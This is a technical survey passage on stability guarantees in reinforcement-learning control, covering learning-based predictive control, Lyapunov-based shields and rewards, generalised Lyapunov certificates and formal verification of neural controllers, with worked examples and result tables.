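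Without further assumptions, no finite data set can guarantee that W contains all future noise. If a new error falls outside W, the learner has to enlarge the set, and the planner may then have no valid plan. Zanon and Gros let the planner violate state constraints at a high penalty so it still returns an action, but the safety guarantee no longer holds. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) uses probabilistic error bounds for estimates of A and B from finite data.

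Adding random noise to the planner's action for exploration could also break the constraints. Gros instead adds a random term to the planner's cost, so the resulting action still satisfies them.

Zanon and colleagues simulate the robust version on a system with position x₁ and velocity x₂:

x₁⁺ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.05u + w₁ and x₂⁺ = 1.1x₂ + 0.1u + w₂.

The stage cost is (x₁ + 3)² + 0.01x₂² + 0.01u², with γ = 0.5. Both states must stay between −1 and 1, so the preferred position, −3, cannot be reached. The horizon is 50 steps. The true noise set is an octagon, which the learner approximates with a four-sided set. Q-learning adjusts the costs, the planner's reference point and the shape of the four-sided set. Every steady state has zero velocity and zero action, so only the position of the reference point can vary.

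The learned noise set contains all the samples. The paper plots the parameters, the temporal-difference error, and the trajectory with the sets that bound it, but it does not report the closed-loop cost or compare the result with the best stabilising policy.

With the printed numbers, the unconstrained discounted policy in this example is stabilising, although Zanon and colleagues say it is not. The Riccati equation gives K ≈ (3.63, 0.81), and both closed-loop eigenvalues have absolute value 0.93. With these numbers, the simulation illustrates how the method handles noise and constraints but does not test what happens when the discounted optimal policy is unstable.

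### Does the method find the best stabilising policy?

In the abstract of the 2022 version, Zanon and colleagues say that the method produces the optimal policy if that policy is stable "and the best stabilizing policy otherwise". The proof covers only the first case. It relies on the infinite-horizon equivalence theorem, whose assumption fails in the running example for γ < 1/3.

The second case needs a different argument, which first requires that the planner can represent the best stabilising policy or come arbitrarily close. With −Kx as the terminal controller and a suitable terminal cost, a planner with stage cost ‖u + Kx‖² + ε‖x‖² can reproduce any stabilising linear feedback u = −Kx as closely as desired if ε is small enough.

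Second, learning must find that policy. Q-learning fits values, and Gros and Zanon point out that a good fit to Q⋆ does not guarantee a good policy. When the optimal policy is unstable, the stability constraint makes a perfect fit impossible, so the learned policy depends on which errors the fitting method allows.

In the running example, fitting values and minimising cost happen to give the same gain. For γ < 1/3 the unconstrained gain is below 1, so a constrained fit normally ends at K = 1, the nearest edge of the stabilising interval. The discounted cost over that interval is also lowest there, so we cannot use the simulation to distinguish the two goals.

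A second input is enough to separate them. Let

x⁺ = 2x + u₁ + u₂ and ℓ = x² + u₁² + u₂²,

with u₁ = −K₁x, u₂ = −K₂x and γ close to 0. Stability requires K₁ + K₂ to lie between 1 and 3. The discounted cost from x = 1 is about 1 + K₁² + K₂², so the best stabilising policies are close to K₁ = K₂ = 0.5, with a cost of 1.5.

We now fit Q⋆, which is almost equal to ℓ, using a planner whose weights on the two squared inputs are fixed at 1. We assume that the training inputs have zero mean and are independent of the state and of each other. Once the initial cost has absorbed the error in x², the mean squared error is proportional to σ₁²K₁² + σ₂²K₂², where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the inputs. If σ₁ = 2σ₂, the best fit is K₁ = 0.2 and K₂ = 0.8. The cost is then 1.68, 12% above the minimum, even though the planner can represent the better policy.

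*Combining system identification with reinforcement learning-based MPC* (2020) notes that Q-learning fits the action-value function only to the distribution of the samples, and that the method may miss the global optimum.

Even a temporal-difference error of zero can be misleading. *Practical Reinforcement Learning of Stabilizing Economic MPC* (2019) considers a tempting shortcut: using the value of a plan one step shorter for the next state. In the running example with γ = 1, a one-step planner then has

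Q_θ(x, u) = x² + u² + p(2x + u)² and V_θ(x⁺) = p(2x + u)²,

so the error is zero for every p. With p = 0.5 the planner appears to fit perfectly, yet its closed loop is x⁺ = 1.33x. The terminal condition would exclude this p, but it would not identify the best of the remaining values.

Policy gradient is the more direct choice because its objective is the closed-loop cost, although it may stop at a local minimum. Q-learning is still used. *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (2025), for example, fits the action-value function, then derives the policy from it. Gros's 2025 lectures still state the "best stabilising policy" result, but for deterministic systems and with the qualification "under some conditions". For stochastic systems, Gros says the mathematics exists but the algorithms do not yet.

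## Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning

The cost of a stable predictive controller's best plan is a Lyapunov function, but the controller has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Other methods keep an ordinary learned policy and use a Lyapunov function W to restrict, reward, check or correct its actions. Each method's guarantee depends on something the designer must supply in advance.

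| Where the Lyapunov function enters | What the designer must supply | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Set of allowed actions | W, and the actions that lower it | Every policy that uses only these actions is stabilising |
| Reward | W, and a proof that some action lowers it in every state | The optimal policy is stabilising |
| Critic (the learned estimate of future cost) | A stabilising policy | The state reaches the goal region in every learning episode |
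| Correction of actions at run time | A model and a baseline controller | The state converges exponentially while the model is accurate and a correction exists |
| Test of a finished policy | The policy, its value function and a simulator | The policy is stabilising, if the test covers every state |

### Allowing only actions that lower W

Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, proposed combining reinforcement learning with Lyapunov-based control design for systems that must reach a target at minimum cost. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed a set of controllers so that any way of switching among them is safe, and let the learner do the switching.

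A shared Lyapunov function W makes this possible. If each controller lowers W by at least a fraction r at every step, then after k steps W is at most (1 − r)ᵏ times its initial value, whichever controllers acted. This guarantee does not depend on the learning algorithm and also holds during exploration. Without a shared W it can fail, as the previous section showed by alternating between the closed loops F₁ and F₂.

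In the running example with W = x² and r = 0.1, the allowed actions satisfy (2x + u)² ≤ 0.9x², so for positive x they lie between −2.95x and −1.05x. At γ = 0.1, the best discounted policy within this set has K ≈ 1.05. Its cost from x = 1 is 2.31, close to the lower limit of 2.22 for stabilising linear policies.

The fixed fraction r is necessary because a learning policy changes over time. Suppose step k, counted from 0, multiplies the state by 1 − 1/(k + 2)². Then W falls at every step, but the state only converges to half its initial value.

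The choice of W also determines which policies the learner can find. With one state variable, x² falls under every stabilising linear feedback, so only the fraction r can rule any of them out. With two state variables, F₁ brings every state to zero in two steps, but W = ‖x‖² rules it out because it first moves (0, 1) to (2, 0), raising W from 1 to 4.

### Rewarding a fall in W

A *control Lyapunov function* is a positive function W such that in every state at least one action achieves W(x⁺) ≤ (1 − r)W(x), for a fixed r > 0. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a method that builds such a function into the reward. Engineers have already used the method to train humanoid robots that walk outdoors. In its basic form the stage cost is

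ℓ_W(x, u) = βW(x) + ρ max{0, W(x⁺) − (1 − r)W(x)}.

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second penalises actions that reduce W by less than the required fraction. The learner may still take such an action if later rewards outweigh the penalty.

Olkin and colleagues prove that the optimal policy for this cost is exponentially stabilising near the target for every discount factor between 0 and 1. The bound C < 1/(1 − γ) from earlier explains why there is no threshold. A controller that always achieves the required fall pays at most

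βW(x) [1 + γ(1 − r) + γ²(1 − r)² + …] = βW(x)/(1 − γ(1 − r)),

and the optimal policy pays no more. A single step costs at least βW(x). We can therefore take C = 1/(1 − γ(1 − r)), which is below 1/(1 − γ) for any r > 0. The optimal value function then falls by at least the fraction r at every step.

This proof works for any ρ, including zero. The new reward secures stability by replacing the original objective with one that does not penalise control effort, which removes the threshold. In the running example with W = x², the optimal gain is K = 2 for every γ > 0, because it brings the state to zero in one step. Under the original stage cost x² + u², this policy has a total cost of 5 from x = 1. That is more than twice the infimum over stabilising gains at γ = 0.1, which is 2.22.

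In practice engineers do penalise effort, and stability then needs an extra condition. Let β = 1, and suppose the controller that lowers W has an effort penalty of at most cW(x). The condition of Olkin and colleagues simplifies to

γ > c/(c + r).

For the original effort cost u² and the controller u = −Kx, this is the threshold K²/(4K − 3) from the section on discount factors, and it is never below 0.75. If the effort cost is only 0.01u², the threshold for K = 1.5 drops to 0.03.

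The penalty on W can stabilise the system well below these thresholds, although the proof does not use it. In the running example at γ = 0.1, with r = 0.1 and the full effort cost u², the optimal gain is 0.27 for ρ = 0. For any ρ above about 0.88, the optimal gain is 1.05, the value at which the penalty reaches zero, because missing the required decrease in W would add more in penalty than it saves in effort.

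The reward that engineers use in training also replaces −βW(x) with β exp(−W(x)/s²), where s is a scale, and caps the penalty for falling short of the required decrease. Bounded rewards are easier to learn from, but this one hardly changes with distance far from the target, so the theorem applies only locally. For γ = 0.99, r = 0.1 and no effort penalty, its condition holds only where W(x) < 2.39s².

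These results concern the exactly optimal policy. If a learned policy always stays within some distance of it, the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target that grows with the policy error. Olkin and colleagues tested this on a double integrator, a mass pushed by a force. They trained a policy with a standard algorithm, and its trajectories from 2,000 sampled starts stayed within the theoretical bound. They also trained a humanoid, the Unitree G1, to follow a periodic walking gait, which it approached from a standing start. The proof does not cover walking because it deals with convergence to a point, while a walking robot converges to a cycle and its feet strike the ground at every step.

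The designer still has to find W first, which is the hard part of Lyapunov's method. For the humanoid, the designer also has to supply a gait that the robot can physically follow.

### Making the critic fall

It is often easier to find some stabilising policy than a Lyapunov function with a good decay rate. Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, start from such a policy, π₀, and use the critic in place of W. Here the critic is a learned function Q̂(x, u) that estimates the total cost of taking action u in state x and following the policy afterwards. Their agent works as follows at each step:

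1. It picks the action u that minimises the last accepted critic in the current state.
2. It searches for new critic weights that fit the observed costs, keep Q̂(x, u) between C₁‖x‖² and C₂‖x‖², and bring Q̂(x, u) at least ν below the last accepted value.
3. If it finds such weights, it accepts them and applies u. Otherwise it keeps the old critic and applies π₀(x).

Osinenko and colleagues prove that if π₀ brings the state to a goal region from every starting point, this agent does too. The agent needs no model. Each accepted update lowers the stored value by at least ν, and this value cannot become negative. With an initial value of 5 and ν = 0.1, for example, the agent can accept at most 50 updates in an episode. After the last update, only π₀ acts, and it takes the state to the goal.

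Convergence comes from π₀. The falling critic limits how often learned actions can interrupt π₀, which prevents the endless switching that could destabilise the system. A smaller ν leaves more room for learning but allows a longer worst-case delay.

The test used a simulated two-wheeled robot that had to reach the origin within 30 seconds, choosing an action every tenth of a second. A high-cost patch near the direct route limited the robot to 1 cm per second. The given controller π₀ ignored the patch. The new agent learned to go round it, reached the target in every episode and had a lower cost than π₀. SARSA, the standard algorithm on which the new agent's critic update is based, never reached the target. A predictive controller with a 15-step horizon had the lowest cost, but it used an exact model of the robot's motion.

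The robot can learn while it works because the guarantee holds in every episode. The guarantee is of little use for a system that nobody can yet stabilise, and the annealing methods described earlier suit such systems better.

### Correcting actions at run time

A shield is a filter between the policy and the system that replaces an unacceptable action with a nearby acceptable one. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, build one for robot arms. A standard adaptive controller supplies the main torque, and a learned policy adds a correction. A neural network L(x) defines

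W(x) = xᵀ(L(x)L(x)ᵀ + εI)x,

which is positive away from the target whatever the network weights are. Training then only has to make W fall.

Robot arms move in continuous time, so the requirement concerns the rate of change of W, which must be at most −αW. For an arm this rate has the form a(x) + b(x)ᵀu, where u is the torque. The acceptable torques therefore lie on one side of a plane, and the nearest one to a given u is

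u − b · max{0, bᵀu + a + αW}/‖b‖².

The robot can evaluate this formula immediately, without a solver. The formula needs a model, because a(x) depends on how the arm moves by itself.

The method breaks down where b(x) = 0. The torque has no immediate effect on W there, so W must already be falling fast enough without it. Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove that an acceptable torque exists in every state if and only if W meets this condition wherever b = 0. These states generally form a surface, which more training does not remove. Near the surface, b is small, so dividing by ‖b‖² can turn a small numerical error into a large torque.

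A shield also selects the replacement action without taking cost into account. This does no harm in the running example, where a shield with W = x² and r = 0.1 changes the unstable gain 0.27 to 1.05, which is also the best allowed gain at γ = 0.1. The result can be worse with two inputs, as in the system x⁺ = 2x + u₁ + u₂ with cost ℓ = x² + u₁² + 4u₂² and γ close to 0. The unconstrained policy applies almost no input, and the nearest stabilising actions split the correction equally between u₁ and u₂, at a cost of about 2.25 from x = 1. The best stabilising policies rely mostly on u₁, which has the lower cost weight, with gains near 0.8 and 0.2 and a cost of about 1.8. Training with the shield in place can find these policies, because the shield leaves them unchanged.

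In simulations of a two-joint arm, the results depended strongly on the load. The following figures are tracking errors in radians under normal friction.

| Load | Adaptive controller alone | With learned policy and shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0.50 | 22.10 |
| 0.2 kg | 0.42 | 3.60 |
| 0.4 kg | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 kg | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 kg | 0.69 | 0.88 |

The improvement at 0.4 kg came mainly from the learned W. In a separate test at this load, W reduced the error by 41%, while a hand-derived function reduced it by 5%. This is evidence of better tracking, but it does not show that W is a valid Lyapunov function, because training only penalised violations at sampled states.

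An error of 22 radians is about three and a half full turns of a joint. Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute it to dividing by a small ‖b‖², and they found that switching off the correction near b = 0 reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. They write that the formal guarantees held throughout the evaluation, but this is hard to accept for the runs without a load. The theorem assumes an accurate model, exact corrections and a state that stays within the operating region, and at least one of these assumptions must have failed.

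A learned W can also become tied to the policy that generated its training data. On a simulated seven-joint arm, training from scratch produced a shield that intervened in 36% of steps. Continuing from an earlier W and policy raised this to about 70%, both with seven different reward functions and in two tests that changed the friction or the assumed mass. The researchers recommend retraining W from scratch whenever the task changes.

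### "Lyapunov" as a limit on constraint cost

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the term in a different sense. They study constrained MDPs, in which each state has a constraint cost d(x) ≥ 0 in addition to the ordinary stage cost. The expected total of d along a trajectory must not exceed a budget d₀. Their Lyapunov function is any L ≥ 0 with L(x₀) ≤ d₀ that is zero once the episode has ended and otherwise satisfies

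d(x) + E[L(x⁺)] ≤ L(x).

We can think of L(x) as the budget that remains in state x. Each step uses up d(x), so the expected budget in the next state must be at most L(x) − d(x). Summing this inequality along the trajectory shows that the expected total of d is at most L(x₀), and so at most d₀. This replaces the constraint on the whole trajectory with a separate constraint in each state, which is linear in the action probabilities.

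The designer must supply a baseline policy that respects the budget. Chow and colleagues construct L as the expected total of d under this policy, plus a small allowance at each step that lets the learner depart from the baseline. If the baseline is close enough to an optimal policy, the permitted set also contains an optimal policy.

The inequality resembles a Lyapunov decrease condition, but L can be zero far from any target and only has to decrease where d is positive. Suppose that in the doubling system d is 1 when x < −0.5 and 0 otherwise. If the policy does nothing from x = 1, d stays at 0, and L(x) = 0 satisfies the discounted inequality for all x ≥ 0, even though the state doubles at every step.

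Chow and colleagues do not need to prove convergence because they either assume that every episode ends within a bounded number of steps or discount future costs. In an endless process without noise or discounting, a finite total of d(x) = ‖x‖² would force the state to converge to zero, so the two meanings of "Lyapunov function" would coincide.

### Certifying a finished policy

The methods above change how an agent learns or acts, whereas Long and colleagues look for a stability certificate for a policy that another algorithm has already produced. The value function is a natural candidate, but with discounting it may rise along stable trajectories. They therefore add a correction to the value function and no longer require the corrected function to fall at every step.

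Let x₁, …, x_M be the next M states after x. A *generalised Lyapunov function* is a continuous function V, zero at the target and positive elsewhere, that satisfies

(1/M) [σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)] < V(x) for every x ≠ 0.

The weights σᵢ are non-negative, may depend on x, and average at least 1. At least one of the next M values must be below V(x), since otherwise the left side could not be smaller. The same argument applies again from that lower state, so V reaches a new low at least once every M steps. If the closed loop is continuous, the argument from the background section shows that these lows tend to zero. The state cannot move far in the fewer than M steps between lows, so it also converges.

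In the closed loop F₁, for example, V = ‖x‖² rises from 1 at (0, 1) to 4 and then falls to 0, so V is not an ordinary Lyapunov function. With M = 2 and weights 0.2 and 1.8, the left side of the condition is (0.2 × 4 + 1.8 × 0)/2 = 0.4, which is below 1, and the condition holds from every other state too.

The relaxed condition does not make any additional policies stable. If the weights are constant and average exactly 1, then for M = 2 the function

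V(x) + (σ₂/2)V(x₁)

is an ordinary Lyapunov function, because its change in one step is exactly the left side of the condition minus the right. In the example it goes from 4.6 to 4 to 0. The benefit is that a simpler V is enough, since the later states supply the rest of the certificate. Long and colleagues propose a different conversion, V(x) + βV(x₁) with β below half the smallest weight, but it does not work here. It rises from less than 1.4 to 4.

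For discounted LQR, Long and colleagues add a quadratic term to the optimal value function and express the condition as linear matrix inequalities. Setting M = 1 gives the earlier result of Postoyan and colleagues, which certifies stability in the running example for γ > 0.809. With M = 2 and weights 1.54 and 0.46, Long and colleagues report a threshold of 0.623, and for larger M their thresholds approach the true value of 1/3.

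The policy is stabilising above all these thresholds, but the printed theorem does not prove it. Its LMIs contain a positive matrix Sᵢ for each step, and a larger Sᵢ gives a lower threshold. In the LMI for the second step, S₂ has a minus sign where the proof needs a plus, so S₂ can be arbitrarily large. In the running example, the weights 0.2 and 1.8 with S₀ = 0.01, S₁ = 1, S₂ = 100 and the scaling constant set to 1 satisfy every printed condition. The theorem would therefore certify stability for all γ above about 0.081, including γ = 0.1, at which the state grows by 73% per step. For linear systems, the exact test of de Brusse and colleagues or a direct eigenvalue calculation is safer.

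The method for nonlinear systems uses only the definition of a generalised Lyapunov function, so this error does not affect it. Long and colleagues set

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + 0.01‖x‖²,

where J is the value function that the reinforcement learning algorithm has learned and φ is a neural network, the "residual". The subtractions make V zero at the target even if J is not, and the last term keeps it positive elsewhere. A second network chooses the weights σᵢ for each state. Training simulates M steps from many random starts and penalises both networks wherever the weighted average exceeds 0.98V(x). The policy itself stays fixed. A simulator is enough, and nobody has to write down the equations of motion.

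The first test was a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the policy had to swing it back and forth to build up speed. Earlier certificates for this task typically covered only a small region around the upright position. The researchers used M = 15, and V sometimes rose along the way but declined overall. In the second test, with M = 20, a cart had to swing a pole upright by moving sideways.

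| System | Algorithms that produced the policies | Sampled test states | States that satisfied the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC | 10,000 | 100% |
| Cart and pole | SAC, TD-MPC | 1,000,000 | 100% |

PPO, SAC and TD-MPC are widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO is missing from the second row because its policy failed to stabilise the cart and pole from some starting states. On one workstation, fitting the certificates took about 40 minutes for the pendulum and four hours for the cart and pole.

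### Why sampled tests are not proofs

The condition must hold at every state, but a finite sample can miss a small region where it fails. If 10,000 independent random states show no violation, we can say with 95% confidence that violations occupy less than about 0.03% of the sampled region. With 1,000,000 states, the limit is about 0.0003%. The cart and pole have four state variables, so violations within even this smaller limit could still fill a box that spans 4% of each variable's range.

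In a dynamical system, a small region where the Lyapunov decrease condition fails can affect trajectories that start far outside it. Suppose the closed loop has a second equilibrium that attracts nearby states. V hardly changes close to that equilibrium, so the condition fails there, but it may hold everywhere else. Trajectories from a large part of the state space could then satisfy the condition for hundreds of steps and still end at the wrong equilibrium. A test that checks M steps ahead detects this only if a sample lands near that equilibrium.

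The tests also excluded a ball around the target, of radius 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart and pole, because learned policies often settle near the target rather than exactly at it. Even a proof for all remaining states would therefore show only that the state keeps returning to this ball, provided it stays within the tested region. The sampled results are good evidence that these policies work, and the tests could have exposed a bad one, but the results do not certify stability in the sense of Lyapunov's theorem.

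### Formally verified regions of attraction

To obtain a proof, Long and colleagues train a new policy together with V and then apply a verifier, a program that bounds a neural network's output over whole regions of states. They look for the largest set S = {x : V(x) ≤ c} in which the M-step condition holds. If the verifier succeeds, S lies inside the region of attraction. The table gives the size of S for three simulated systems. The units differ between systems, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

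| System | State variables | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 | Share of the search region at M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 | 16% |
| Vehicle following a circular path | 2 | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 | 66% |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 | 4% |

Random sampling is used only to measure the size of S, and the proof covers every state in S. Between M = 1 and M = 3, the verified region more than doubles for the pendulum and grows by about 10% for the other two systems. Most of the gain comes from the second step.

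The drawback is that the state can now leave S, which an ordinary Lyapunov function would prevent, as long as it returns within M steps. With the weights 0.4 and 1.6 used for the pendulum at M = 2, V could in principle rise to almost five times its current value for one step. The verifier checks that these excursions stay inside the search region. If there are forbidden states outside S, the designer needs a separate proof that the trajectory avoids them.

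Verification also takes longer as M increases. The verifier has to follow the closed loop through M steps, and its bounds become looser with each pass through the policy network, so it must split the state space into more pieces to reach a conclusion. Long and colleagues therefore stop at M = 3, choose fixed weights by grid search instead of using a second network, and keep the policy networks only eight units wide. They say that formally verifying ordinary reinforcement learning policies, together with learned weights and certificates, is still too demanding for existing tools.

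## Training neural controllers with formally verified certificates

Long and colleagues trained the policy and its certificate together to obtain a proof that covers every state in a region. Researchers have trained the two together since 2019, mostly with an ordinary Lyapunov function instead of a multi-step one. One neural network is the controller π, another is the Lyapunov function W, and training adjusts both until a verifier can prove the Lyapunov conditions. The verifier needs the system's equations of motion, or a learned model with a known error bound.

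### The training loop

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, state the property to prove for a box B around the target, a level c > 0 and a fraction r > 0:

if x is in B and W(x) < c, then W(x⁺) ≤ (1 − r)W(x) and x⁺ is in B,

where x⁺ = f(x, π(x)). If W is also zero at the target and positive elsewhere, the sublevel set {x in B : W(x) < c} lies inside the region of attraction.

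Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, describe a typical training procedure:

1. Train π to imitate the LQR feedback for the linearised system. Starting both networks from random weights often fails, because the random controller may make the closed loop unstable.
2. Keep π fixed and train W on sampled states. The loss is the average of max{0, W(x⁺) − W(x) + m}, where m is a small margin, plus a similar penalty wherever W is not clearly positive.
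3. Search for counterexamples. Start from random states and move each one by gradient ascent towards a larger W(x⁺) − W(x). Keep every state at which W does not fall.
4. Add these states to the training set, train both networks on it, and repeat the search at regular intervals.
5. Run the verifier on the whole region. If it finds a violation, add that state to the training set and return to step 4.
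6. Once the verifier succeeds, compute the largest c for which the sublevel set stays inside the verified region.

Computer scientists call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The fast gradient search finds most violations, so the slow verifier runs only a few times. Shi and colleagues point out that the loss also needs a term that rewards a large region. Otherwise training can succeed trivially by making W so large that almost no state satisfies W(x) < c.

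### How a verifier covers every state

The early work mostly used satisfiability solvers, which search for values that make a formula true. The user enters the negation of the Lyapunov condition, and if the solver proves that no state in the region being checked satisfies the negation, the condition holds throughout that region. The usual solver, dReal, divides the region into boxes and bounds each expression over each box.

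Mixed-integer programming suits networks built from ReLU units, which output z = max(0, y) for an input y. If y lies between l < 0 and h > 0, the constraints

z − s = y, 0 ≤ z ≤ ha, 0 ≤ s ≤ −l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1,

describe the unit exactly. With a = 1 they force z = y, and with a = 0 they force z = 0. The solver then maximises W(x⁺) − W(x) over a cell of the state space, and a negative maximum verifies the cell. Each unit whose sign can change within the cell adds a yes-or-no variable, so the number of combinations can double with every unit. Nonlinear dynamics also need linear upper and lower bounds in each cell, which can make the solver reject a valid W.

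Most recent work uses bound propagation with branch and bound. Suppose the action in the running example must lie between −1 and 1. Let the controller be −1.5x, clipped to these limits, and let W(x) = |x|. Small ReLU networks can represent both functions exactly. For 0.4 ≤ x ≤ 0.6, x⁺ = 0.5x, so W halves. Bounding the two terms of x⁺ separately puts 2x between 0.8 and 1.2 and the action between −0.9 and −0.6, which only shows that x⁺ lies between −0.1 and 0.6. W(x) may be as low as 0.4, so these intervals cannot rule out a rise of 0.2. They are too wide because they ignore that both terms depend on the same x.

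Branching means splitting the box and checking each part. In the example, the boxes [0.4, 0.45], [0.45, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.6] all pass. Linear bound propagation needs less splitting because it carries bounds that are linear in x through the network. Here it keeps the action as −1.5x, obtains x⁺ = 0.5x and verifies the original box without splitting. The bounds become approximate where a ReLU unit's input changes sign inside the box. The most widely used tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which processes many boxes in parallel on a graphics processor.

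Two papers from 2026 reduce the approximation error in other ways. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) divides the region along the boundaries where the ReLU units of W switch. W is linear plus a constant on each piece, so its minimum lies at a corner, and checking the corners is enough to prove that W is positive. Its gradient is constant on each piece, so the dynamics are the only nonlinear part of the decrease condition. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses smooth networks with a built-in limit on their slope. This also limits their curvature, so a Taylor expansion at the centre of a box gives tight bounds over the whole box.

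Yarbrough and colleagues prove that verifying a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so no verification method can be fast on every problem unless P = NP. A single state that violates the Lyapunov conditions is enough to refute a false certificate, but proving that a certificate is valid can take exponential time.

### What a pass proves

Verifying that W falls throughout a box proves only that the sublevel sets of W inside the box belong to the region of attraction, because a step from elsewhere in the box can leave it. In the running example, the gain K = 2.9 takes the state from 1 to −0.9. If a verifier checks only −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1, W = x² passes, but this step leaves the verified region, so the proof covers only |x| < 0.5. Ledesma Martin and Pauli find a suitable level c for the sublevel set by taking the smallest value of W among the states just outside the region that the system could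 reach in one step.

States near the target need separate treatment, because the required decrease in W tends to zero there while the verifier's error may not. In the bound propagation example, plain intervals verify a box from l to h only if h < 1.25l. Covering the states from 0.01 to 0.6 therefore takes at least 19 boxes, and no finite number of boxes can extend the cover all the way to 0.

A trained network may also violate the condition near the target, and more splitting cannot remove a real violation. For example, if the controller outputs −1.5x + 0.01, the state comes to rest at 0.02 instead of 0, and W = |x| does not decrease when x is between about −0.007 and 0.02. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion*, found this kind of error in published work. The released controllers of one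 earlier method did not output the action that holds the system at the target. In the code for another, the vehicle in a path-following task received zero steering at the target, although staying on a circular path requires some steering. Li, Zhong and colleagues avoid this error by subtracting the network's output at the target and adding the correct action.

Most methods leave out a small set around the target and prove a weaker result. Li and colleagues verify that W decreases wherever c₁ ≤ W(x) ≤ c₂ and that no trajectory leaves through the edge of the training region. Every trajectory that starts with W ≤ c₂ therefore reaches the set W ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there, which is a form of practical stability. Wei and colleagues allow persistent disturbances and also prove that the state ends up near the target and stays there.

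To prove convergence to the target itself, one can add a test based on the linearised system. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does this for a controller that keeps an iron ball at a chosen height. It uses dReal to verify the Lyapunov conditions away from the target, and the eigenvalues of the linearised closed loop for the remaining region around it. The eigenvalues alone show only that trajectories starting in some neighbourhood of the target converge to it, so a complete proof must also show that this neighbourhood contains the region excluded from the dReal check.

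### From satisfiability solvers to bound propagation

Ledesma Martin and Pauli trace this work through four main papers. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together for continuous-time systems and verified them with a satisfiability solver. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) moved to discrete time and mixed-integer programming, and modelled the system with a neural network. Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023) extended this to general nonlinear dynamics and introduced the gradient search for counterexamples. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) replaced mixed-integer programming with bound propagation and also treated controllers that have access to only part of the state.

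Verification was still slow. Yang and colleagues needed 8.9 hours to verify a controller that had to estimate part of the state of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Shi and colleagues attribute such times to the training method. Removing individual counterexamples makes the condition true at those states but does not make the verifier's bounds tight. They therefore train on boxes of states instead of points, using the verifier's upper bound on the violation in each box as the loss. During training, they split boxes that remain unverified along the dimension that lowers the loss most. This cut verification from 8.9 hours to 0.8 and enlarged the verified region 164-fold. For the same quadrotor with full state information, the time fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds, and the verified region was 16 times larger.

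### Zubov sampling

The size of the training box can also limit the certified region. If the box is too small, the sublevel set cannot grow beyond it. If it is too large, most random samples lie far outside the region of attraction and contribute little to training. In Li and colleagues' cart-pole example, the final region fills less than 1% of the training box.

Their solution relies on a theorem by the Russian mathematician Vladimir Zubov, which describes the region of attraction exactly. In continuous time, where f(x) is the velocity of the state, one such function is

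W(x) = tanh( a ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt ), with a > 0 and the integral over all future time.

W is 0 at the target and approaches 1 at the edge of the region of attraction, because trajectories that start closer to the edge take increasingly long to converge. For trajectories that start outside the region, the integral is infinite and W is 1.

In the discrete-time analogue of the running example, the sum of all future |xₖ| replaces the integral. With the controller −1.5x, cut off at ±1, and a = 0.2, W is 0.20 at x = 0.5, 0.84 at x = 0.99 and 0.99 at x = 0.9999. At x = 1 the state never moves, so the sum is infinite and W = 1. An ordinary Lyapunov function such as |x| also decreases everywhere inside this region, but its value does not indicate where the region ends.

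Li and colleagues use this property to choose training data. In the first stage, half the samples come from states where the current W is below a threshold near 1, and half from states where it is as close to 1 as possible. The training box starts small, and at regular intervals the algorithm simulates trajectories from inside the estimated region and enlarges the box to contain all those that converge. W can be trained on short trajectories, because the integral splits into a short simulated piece and the value of W at its end, as in the Bellman equation. The second stage is the usual counterexample loop.

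The table gives the average volume of the resulting regions over five runs. Volumes are comparable only within a row.

| System | State variables | Best earlier method | Two-stage method | Check of the two-stage result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20.2 | 57.6 | Formal, 4 seconds |
| Double integrator | 2 | 130 | 303 | Formal, 3 seconds |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | Formal, 4 seconds |
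| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 306 | 1,169 | Formal, 4 seconds |
| Path tracking, wide steering range | 2 | 24.1 | 122 | Formal, 4 seconds |
| Path tracking, narrow steering range | 2 | 14.9 | 73.8 | Formal, 4 seconds |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | Formal, 21 hours |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 49.9 | 19,100 | Gradient search only |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 44.5 | 6.6 million | Gradient search only |
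| Ducted fan | 6 | None | 43,100 | Gradient search only |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | None | 1.2 billion | Simulation only |

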